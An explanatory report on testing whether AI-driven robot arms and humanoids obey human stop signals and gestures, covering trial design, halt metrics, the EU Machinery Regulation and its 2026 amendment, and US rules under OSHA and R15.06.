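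The manufacturer usually writes the safety case and may overlook a hazard. For example, a safety case written before Waymo's 2025 software release could have listed as a benefit the software that kept cars from blocking buses, without considering that it might send a car past a school bus. An independent reviewer should therefore look for flaws in the argument. A safety case is also much harder to make for a humanoid carrying hot oil, because the robot has no simple safe way to stop.

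### A test set based on the robot's likely errors

General tests of task success leave out most of the errors that matter to people nearby. A better test set would include the following situations:

| Situation | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal at every stage of a task | A raised palm or "stop" while the arm waits, approaches, hovers above the part, grips it, carries it or inserts it | Halt without dropping the part |
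| Signals from unfamiliar people | Someone with thick gloves, a strong accent or a tremor, who wasn't in the training data | The same as for anyone else |
| Gestures not meant for the robot | A worker greets a colleague, scratches her ear or reaches for a shelf | Continue if she is far enough away |
| Missing or impossible instructions | Silence, garbled text or a request for an object that isn't there | Hold still, then ask or explain |
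| Several people at once | One person says "go" while another raises a palm | Halt |
| A clear instruction and its ambiguous twin | "The ceramic mug" and "the mug", when there is also a glass one | Act on the first and ask about the second |

Engineers should devote the most trials to covering the stages of the task, because learned policies in paired-instruction and takeover tests often ignored a change of instruction once the gripper was near an object. If 50 people each give one stop signal at each of the six stages, the test has 300 trials. If the robot obeys every signal, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% overall but 6% at each stage. Lowering the bound to 1% at every stage would take 300 people and 1,800 trials. A smaller laboratory could concentrate on the moments just before and after the grasp.

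The certified safety system has to stay on during these trials, but it can hide the gesture recogniser's mistakes. If a volunteer raises her palm inside the monitored zone, the distance sensor halts the arm even if the recogniser missed the gesture, so the test appears to succeed. She should signal from outside the zone, and the engineers should record which part of the robot triggered each halt.

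They should measure at least:

- *Time to halt*, from the moment her hand starts to rise, or the word begins, until the arm is still. Starting the clock when the software recognises the signal would leave out much of the delay.
- *Distance travelled* in that time, including by anything the arm is carrying.
- *Objects dropped or knocked over*, both during the halt and for a minute afterwards, since some policies hold an object at first and then let go.
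- *False stops* per shift of ordinary work.
- *Needless questions* per 100 clear instructions.
- *Tasks completed*, because an arm that never moves would have a perfect record on missed stops.

Averages can hide the most dangerous results. If 19 stops take 0.4 seconds and one takes 2.4 seconds, the average is only 0.5 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the arm could travel about 2.4 metres during the slowest stop, so engineers should report the longest times as well as the average.

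False stops are easier to test than missed stops because workers make thousands of ordinary hand movements every day. A factory might accept one false stop per shift of 10,000 such movements. By the rule of three, 30,000 movements without a false stop would show that the robot meets this standard, and the factory could record them in three shifts.

The engineers should also set the pass marks before the tests begin and keep some of the trials secret. Otherwise a developer could train the robot to pass the test without making it better at anything else.

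### What EU law requires

The European Union has included words and gestures in a product-safety law, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, and a table from IBF Solutions shows the correction. Dealers can keep selling machines that reached the market under the old directive before the changeover.

One clause covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt them to "respond to people adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machine must also tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

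This requirement is weaker than it may seem. It is in the section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, tiredness and stress. The clause gives no error rate, time limit or test. A manufacturer could also argue that gestures aren't relevant to its robot arm because workers control it with buttons.

Other clauses are stricter about what the machine does:

- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
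- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. An arm that gradually learned to ignore one worker's raised palm could break this rule.
- No machine may start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once somebody has given a stop command.
- Nothing that the machine holds may fall or fly out.
- Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data about their safety decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that the data last for a year, so that authorities can check whether the machine complies.

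The rules on stopping and starting would also affect some of the designs described earlier. The rules allow an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, which seems to permit a humanoid that kneels. Restarting normally requires someone to deliberately use a control meant for that purpose, so the arm that restarts whenever it hears "okay" would probably break the rules.

It isn't clear whether a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, as many VLA policies do, counts as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), an industry website, argues that it does, because it can respond to situations it has never encountered. But the regulation's references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" more naturally describe machines that keep changing. A cautious manufacturer would assume that the clauses apply, since a frozen model can misread people as badly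 as one that keeps learning.

### When an outside body has to check the robot

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them cover self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. Camera software that stops an arm when it detects a person could therefore need an outside assessment. A VLA policy that only moves parts probably wouldn't, even though it might start work before anyone has given it a task. The manufacturer would still have to show that the whole machine is safe.

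This gives manufacturers a reason to describe a palm recogniser as a convenience instead of a safety function. But the description alone doesn't settle the matter, because AI can also count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people, according to a UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). A recogniser has a good claim to be a convenience if it can only add extra stops, but not if it can also cancel a stop.

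The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 so that machinery makers would not have to follow two sets of rules for the same safety system, one in the regulation and one in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

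For about a year and a half, then, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new AI requirements. Its general safety rules will still hold, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their systems comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes. According to the UK memorandum, few machines are likely to meet the high-risk definition for now, partly because the definition excludes AI that only improves performance or convenience.

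The amendment also lets member states allow tests of high-risk machinery AI under real conditions, provided they set detailed rules and notify the Commission first. Such tests could provide the evidence on rare errors that laboratory tests can't, but the workers involved would need the same certified protection as anyone else near a robot.

### How the United States does it

The United States has no equivalent law for workplace robots. According to *Robotics*, a page from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry. Its general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs still apply, and some states have stricter rules.

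Most of the technical detail comes from a voluntary standard, R15.06. According to The Robot Report, its 2025 edition adopts both parts of the revised ISO 10218 and adds a third part for companies that use the robots. An arm built to ISO 10218 can therefore have much the same safety functions in Ohio as in Germany. OSHA's page still lists the 2012 edition of R15.06.

A voluntary standard can matter in law. In a letter about an earlier edition of R15.06, OSHA (2002) said that such standards are mandatory only if it adopts them. But employers have a general duty to protect workers from hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and OSHA can penalise those that don't. Mehta (2025) links the new edition to the same duty. An employer who ignored the standard might struggle to argue that an injury such as a crushed hand was unforeseeable.

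The EU and US differ mainly in who has to act, and when. In the EU, the manufacturer must show that a robot is safe before selling it. In the US, OSHA's rules apply to the employer, and an inspector may not look at the robot until somebody has complained or been hurt. The US approach lets companies try new robots sooner but gives workers less assurance about a machine that nobody outside the company has checked.

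Neither system sets a maximum rate of missed gestures. Regulators have little research to build on, at least for humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology.

NIOSH is asking which tests would show how safe humanoid robots are in realistic work. This is one of eight questions the agency published on 23 November 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). It proposes no new rules and will accept comments until 22 February 2027. A shared test set for stop signals would be a useful answer, especially if manufacturers had to publish the number of trials along with the number of missed signals.
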